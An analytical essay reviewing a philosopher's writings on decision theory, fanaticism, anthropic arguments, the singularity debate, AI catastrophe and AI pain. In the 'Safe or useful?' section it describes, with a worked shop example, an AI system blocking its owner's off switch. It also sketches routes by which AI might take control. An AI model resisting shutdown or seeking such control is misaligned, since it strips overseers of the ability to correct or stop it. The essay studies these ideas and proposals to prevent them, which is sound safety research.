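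The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggested that everyone eventually reaches a level beyond which they can't reason, and should decide at that level. Harris thinks it is too demanding to reason as far as you can every time. In one example, Baxter is walking to an important presentation and sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up would take about two seconds, which works out at $90 an hour, so it isn't obvious whether he should. But it would be ludicrous for him to sit down in the gutter and think until exhausted. Harris also finds Trammell's solution too demanding, because it could require Baxter to calculate the limit of an infinite series.

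Harris's own solution is to treat further thought as one of the options. Baxter must now take the coin, leave it or think for longer, so every choice is forced. Harris's principle is "when forced, do your best", which means choosing whatever looks best given what you currently think. The regress ends as soon as more thinking looks worse than acting. Baxter can gain at most five cents by thinking, so a few seconds are enough. Somebody who sees a child drowning should act at once, while Ada should think for a long time.

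This is good advice, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved, because you can also be unsure whether to keep thinking, and you need some standard to judge what "looks best". Harris replies that a quick, intuitive judgement is enough to start with. Harris admits that the principle can't help somebody who doubts the principle itself, but says rival solutions share this problem. The essay explains how a sensible person stops thinking, but it doesn't show that the judgement they stop with is rational.

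Harris also considers minds with no limit on how far they can reason. If thinking used no resources, they would have no reason to stop under the principle, but Harris dismisses this case as physically impossible. If each thought used a little energy, a mind that reasoned as far as it could would use up the whole universe and leave nothing worth deciding about. In the forum post, Harris calls the solution "pretty general and vague" and asks others to test a more precise version.

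### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If high stakes can outweigh low probability, as they do for Jill, an option with high enough stakes might outweigh everything else. Harris mostly set this problem aside in the thesis but returned to it in 2024, in the summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism is the view that for any tiny probability and any modest guaranteed good, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the guaranteed good. Wilkinson defends this view by arguing that every alternative is worse. Harris presents the argument as three decisions that an opponent has to make.

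The first is about a series of trades. You start with one unit of value for certain. Someone offers to multiply your prize by ten billion if you let your chance of winning it fall by one in ten million. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 9,999,999 trades, you have a one in ten million chance of a prize with about 100 million zeros. If every trade was an improvement, this gamble is better than the certainty you started with, and fanaticism is true. An opponent of fanaticism must turn down one of the trades or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

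The next principle, scale independence, is that your choice shouldn't change if every payoff doubles. (In Harris's garbled example, anyone who would save one life rather than two would also save two million rather than one million.) Opponents who keep this principle must ignore some tiny probabilities completely, however large the prize, while caring about others that are almost identical. They would sometimes give up a chance of a vast prize for a very slightly higher chance of a ten-millionth of a unit. Opponents who drop the principle will reason differently about large and small versions of the same choice.

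One way to drop it is to let each extra unit of value count for a little less, so that the total can never pass a ceiling. But how close the world is to the ceiling depends on everything valuable that has ever happened, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A donor might therefore have to study Egyptian history before choosing a charity. The opponent can avoid this only by making the choice depend on the donor's beliefs about Egypt. The donor might then have to choose one charity while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learnt about Egypt.

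The most promising reply is to question whether one of the two gambles must always be better. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that we can't consistently satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism, but suggests that people who dislike fanaticism can take a middle position, on which neither the tiny chance nor the sure thing has to be better. This would break the series of trades, which works only if every trade is a definite improvement. The reply resembles Harris's view that we can compare moral theories only sometimes.

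Harris takes no position on fanaticism in the summary. In the thesis, Harris is sympathetic to letting high stakes outweigh low probabilities and gives the example of insuring a house against an unlikely fire. However, in a forum comment on Thorstad's paper, Harris expresses some unease about infinite stakes.

The summary concludes that Wilkinson's argument strengthens the case for projects such as lobbying for nuclear disarmament, if their potential impact is large enough. Fanaticism implies that some prize would be large enough, but not that any real project offers one. Many opponents of fanaticism would support disarmament anyway, for the same reason that they buy fire insurance. The argument matters more for strong longtermism. Varley notes in a summary of the same paper that Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against their view.

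### What our own existence is evidence for

The other two summaries are about what we can learn from the fact that we exist here and now. Harris introduces Thomas's paper on simulations with an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People in the future might run millions of detailed simulations of the 21st century, and the simulated inhabitants would believe they really lived in it. If there are many more simulated people than real ones, we are probably simulated. Harris points out that this argument is only as strong as our belief that there are so many simulated people. If you put the chance of that at one in three, Bostrom's argument can make you only about one-third confident that you are simulated.

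Thomas (2021) concludes in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, using a new argument that avoids some of the objections to Bostrom's. Thomas also rejects the common idea that discovering many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make it more likely that we live in one.

Thomas considers how much the argument depends on an internalist view of evidence, on which two people with identical experiences have the same evidence. On the rival view, somebody who sees a real tree has evidence that a simulated person lacks, and might rule out being simulated. A more serious problem is that similar arguments suggest we are probably Boltzmann brains, brains that form briefly by chance out of random matter. A Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust its memories of physics, including the physics that makes such brains seem likely. Simulated people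 would have a milder version of this problem, because what they know about computers comes from inside the simulation.

The last summary is of Mogensen's "Doomsday rings twice", in which learning that we are among the most important people in history raises the probability of near-term extinction from 5% to 98%. Harris's figures imply that about a thousand times as many people will ever live if humanity avoids early extinction. If only a fixed number of people can be among the most important, a randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to be one of them in the shorter history. Finding that we are among them therefore multiplies the odds of extinction by a thousand, from 1:19 to about 53:1.

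The claim that we are so important is the weak point. If it would be an astonishing coincidence for us to be among the most important people ever, we could conclude that we probably aren't. Mogensen accepts this response, and MacAskill argues similarly in the hinge of history paper. But it is awkward for longtermists, because their case for trying to improve the distant future is weaker if we have less influence over it.

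## What has Harris written about risk from AI?

Harris's one summary about AI for GPI explains a paper in which David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to become vastly more intelligent than people in a short time. Harris has also drafted two papers on AI risk. One argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without such a leap in intelligence, and the other that an AI system can't be both useful and willing to let people shut it down. Only the abstracts of these two papers seem to be public.

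### Why Thorstad doubts the singularity

According to the singularity hypothesis, self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, imagines a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The usual argument for the hypothesis is that an AI system good enough to do AI research could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI could get close to human intelligence, but doubts that it could then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become far more intelligent than us.

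Even exponential growth might be too slow for this. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity at a fixed date. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad warns against extending such curves. A 1960 model extended one for the world's population and predicted infinitely many people by 2026.

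Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and Harris explains Thorstad's four other reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, from 1971 to 2014. But the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so they needed far more of it to keep the same pace. Similarly, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline in productivity, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

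Bottlenecks could also slow AI progress. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can run faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad says that algorithms consist of processes such as search, computation and storage, but Harris says that AI progress relies on improving them. A forum reader, calebp, objected that few people think search or storage matters much for progress, which is a problem with Harris's wording more than with Thorstad's argument. A better objection from calebp was that researchers can often replace one input with another. If they run short of data, they can use more computing power to generate it, or look for algorithms that need less.

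Physical and financial limits are harder to get around. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, ability seems to grow more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so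 a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

### The case for a singularity

Chalmers argues that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case can't show that the pattern continues through many rounds of improvement, and that this case comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and didn't invent the computer.

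Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the rate of improvement is the effort going into AI design divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement requires. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, intelligence grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to I². Bostrom supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months.

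Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was nowhere near constant. He also finds Bostrom's other reasons too weak to support the hypothesis. Developers could improve an AI system by giving it better hardware or the whole Library of Congress to learn from, but Bostrom doesn't show that this would produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever piece of programming might be enough, which Thorstad considers a restatement of the hypothesis rather than evidence for it.

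### Can growth speed up if ideas get harder to find?

Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, replied to Harris's forum post after reading only the summary. He thought Thorstad had confused a very fast takeoff with slower growth that still accelerates. Sevilla cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and argued that standard economic models predict accelerating growth once AI can do most useful work, even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

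In the standard model, technology A grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the amount of research labour, λ is the return to that labour, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. But if AI does the research and AI labour grows in step with A, we can replace L with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in technology makes growth about eight times as fast. If β is 1.1 instead, growth falls to about an eighth of its original rate.

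Thorstad's figures for computer chips support Sevilla's argument here. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million, while the research needed to maintain that pace rose only eighteen-fold. In the model, this makes β about a fifth of λ. AI labour that grew as fast as chip capacity would easily have made up for the increasing difficulty. The bottlenecks are a better objection, because the model assumes that AI can completely replace human researchers and that nothing else, such as factories, is in short supply.

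Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, which he said most economists regard as a fringe idea. The paper separates the two in a footnote, which Harris left out of the summary. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw no real difference between the two, because economists generally think new technology is the main cause of long-term growth.

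Sevilla also said that growth has accelerated for most of human history, and cited China's 10% annual growth as a sign of what is possible. Thorstad correctly replied that steady growth of 10% is fast but isn't accelerating. He was less convincing when he called Sevilla's historical claim "deeply misleading", because, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, growth that gets faster over the centuries has accelerated.

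Harris, now giving a personal view rather than Thorstad's, wasn't convinced that Erdil and Besiroglu had a good counterargument, because an economy growing ten times as fast needn't bring a significant chance of human extinction. Harris suspected that people were arguing about two different kinds of AI, one that can do most economically useful work and one that can overpower all of humanity however hard we resist. Harris thought a further argument was needed to get from the first to the second. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a definition in between, that the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade. That requires growth of about 26% a year, which would be extraordinary but could leave humans firmly in control.

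### What has happened since 2024

Another commenter, RobertM, asked what evidence could convince Thorstad, short of a singularity starting. One possible answer is in the paper, where Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of ability that consistently shows exponential growth, and said that nobody had. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since published one. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that AI can complete half the time. Kwa, who helped to design the measure, reported in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that this length had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled roughly every three and a half months. He warned that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. Errors of that size make a single estimate unreliable, but they can't easily account for a sixfold rise.

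If that pace continued, a thousandfold increase would take about three years. Thorstad could repeat his reply to Chalmers, since a sixfold rise is fewer than three doublings and the trend might soon level off.

A singularity would also require AI to become very good at AI research in particular, and one test of research skill gave a less impressive result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the test measures agreement with human opinion, not how well the chosen research turns out, and judging proposals is only one part of a researcher's work.

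An AI system could handle much longer tasks than today's systems can and still be far less intelligent than the machines in Thorstad's definition, so Thorstad may still be right that the singularity hypothesis is false. But he was too confident when he wrote in 2024 that its falsity "should be uncontroversial".

### Catastrophe without a singularity

Harris's draft "Existential risk from artificial intelligence in the absence of a singularity" starts where the summary ends. In the abstract, on the Future of Life Institute's website, Harris accepts that several arguments for AI risk rely on rapid self-improvement, but claims that this assumption is unnecessary because AI of "broadly human-level performance" would be enough to create plausible paths to catastrophe. This would be the further argument that Harris had asked for on the forum.

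Thorstad welcomes attempts of this kind but thinks they face three difficulties, which Harris's summary doesn't mention. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so it is harder to see how one system could take control of the world. Weaker systems would also have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money, persuasion and weapons. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be richer and better informed, so it could make sense to leave the problem to them.

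The last of these is less convincing now, because AI has improved quickly since Thorstad wrote and the danger looks less distant. Harris could avoid the difficulty about world control by describing a catastrophe that doesn't involve a single takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes an "accumulative" route to such a catastrophe, as an alternative to a sudden, decisive event. Harris's profile also lists disempowerment and permanent totalitarianism as risks, and neither requires AI to kill everyone.

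It is harder to say whether human-level systems would be powerful enough. They have advantages that individual people lack, since a company can run thousands of copies of the same system at once. But the abstract doesn't describe any of the paper's paths to catastrophe, so it leaves out this part of the argument. The general idea isn't new. Krakovna (2015) had already discussed it on the same website in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, and Thorstad lists several more recent attempts.

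### Safe or useful?

In the other draft, "Safe or useful? An impossibility theorem for AI safety", Harris claims that AI systems that let us shut them down won't be useful, because they will choose stochastically dominated options.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success, and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, a 60% chance of winning £10 dominates a 50% chance of winning £10. Choosing the dominated option looks like a mistake however you feel about risk.

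The abstract doesn't include the proof, but an invented example shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose an AI system runs a shop. It earns £100 if its owner switches it off at noon, and £1,000 if it runs until evening. If it leaves the off switch alone, there is a 50% chance that the owner will switch it off at noon. If it tries to block the switch, that chance falls to 10%. But the attempt takes time away from the shop, so the remaining 90% is split between a 60% chance that it earns £1,000 by evening and a 30% chance that it earns only £700.

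| Chance of earning | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| At least £100 | 100% | 100% |
| At least £700 | 50% | 90% |
| At least £1,000 | 50% | 60% |

Blocking the switch stochastically dominates leaving it alone. A system that cared only about money and avoided dominated options would therefore resist its owner.

Elliott Thornley, the GPI philosopher who wrote some of the institute's earlier summaries, has proposed a solution. The institute's *History of GPI* lists four of Thornley's papers on the problem from 2024 and 2025, one with four co-authors. Thornley would train AI systems to have preferences between outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Such a system doesn't prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. In the example, both options earn £100 if shutdown comes at noon.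 If the system runs until evening, leaving the switch alone earns £1,000, while blocking it earns £900 on average. Leaving the switch alone is therefore as good for one shutdown time and better for the other. Thornley calls this relation timestep dominance, and a system that follows it will leave the switch alone.

Harris is therefore right that a system of this kind can choose a stochastically dominated option. But the system can still be useful, because it earns as much as it can for as long as its owner lets it run. Blocking the switch earns more only by overruling an owner who wanted it to stop. Harris's objection is stronger when the interruption is accidental. A system with no preference about when it stops might not charge its own battery, so its designers would need to distinguish breakdowns from deliberate shutdowns.

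The abstract is also puzzling. Harris writes that useful systems will resist shutdown "because they satisfy time-step dominance", citing an unpublished manuscript by Thornley, but in Thornley's proposal timestep dominance keeps a system from resisting. Harris may have made a mistake, or Thornley may have used the term differently in an early draft.

Thornley and four colleagues tested a version of the idea in "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice", which they presented in 2025. They trained simple agents to move around a small simulated grid, and gave them less reward if they kept choosing the same running time. The agents learned to vary how long they ran while still pursuing their goals effectively. This shows that agents can do both in a simple setting, but not that the training would work on a system clever enough to understand what its trainers want.

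*Risk-Averse AIs* describes a different safeguard, training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If its goals turned out to be bad, it would often prefer a likely, modest payment to an unlikely rebellion, so people could pay it to cooperate. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so a system this cautious can still pass Harris's test of usefulness. But caution alone wouldn't make it accept shutdown. In the shop example, it would still block the switch unless the owner offered to pay it for stopping, because anyone who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the dominant option.

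### Could AI feel pain?

Harris's later work also concerns harm that people might do to AI. The University of Oxford's *Philosophy of Mind Seminar* (2025) scheduled a talk by Harris for that October on whether AI could meet the scientific criteria for pain, but the talk was cancelled. In the talk's abstract, Harris argues that researchers could find out whether AI systems feel pain and deserve moral consideration by adapting their tests for pain in animals.

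Some philosophers think that only living organisms can feel pain. Harris replies that there isn't enough scientific evidence to make biology a criterion for pain, and that AI could meet the other criteria if researchers restated them in terms of what a system does. Harris also thinks it would be wrong to ignore evidence of pain just because attributing pain to a machine might be morally reckless.

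The hardest objection to these tests is that AI might only imitate pain. Harris says that philosophers are too quick to rule out systems that simulate or mimic thought, but imitation is a bigger problem for these tests than for most. A rat that guards an injured leg can't have learned to do so from books, but a chatbot's training data contains many human descriptions of pain, so it could give all the right answers without feeling anything.
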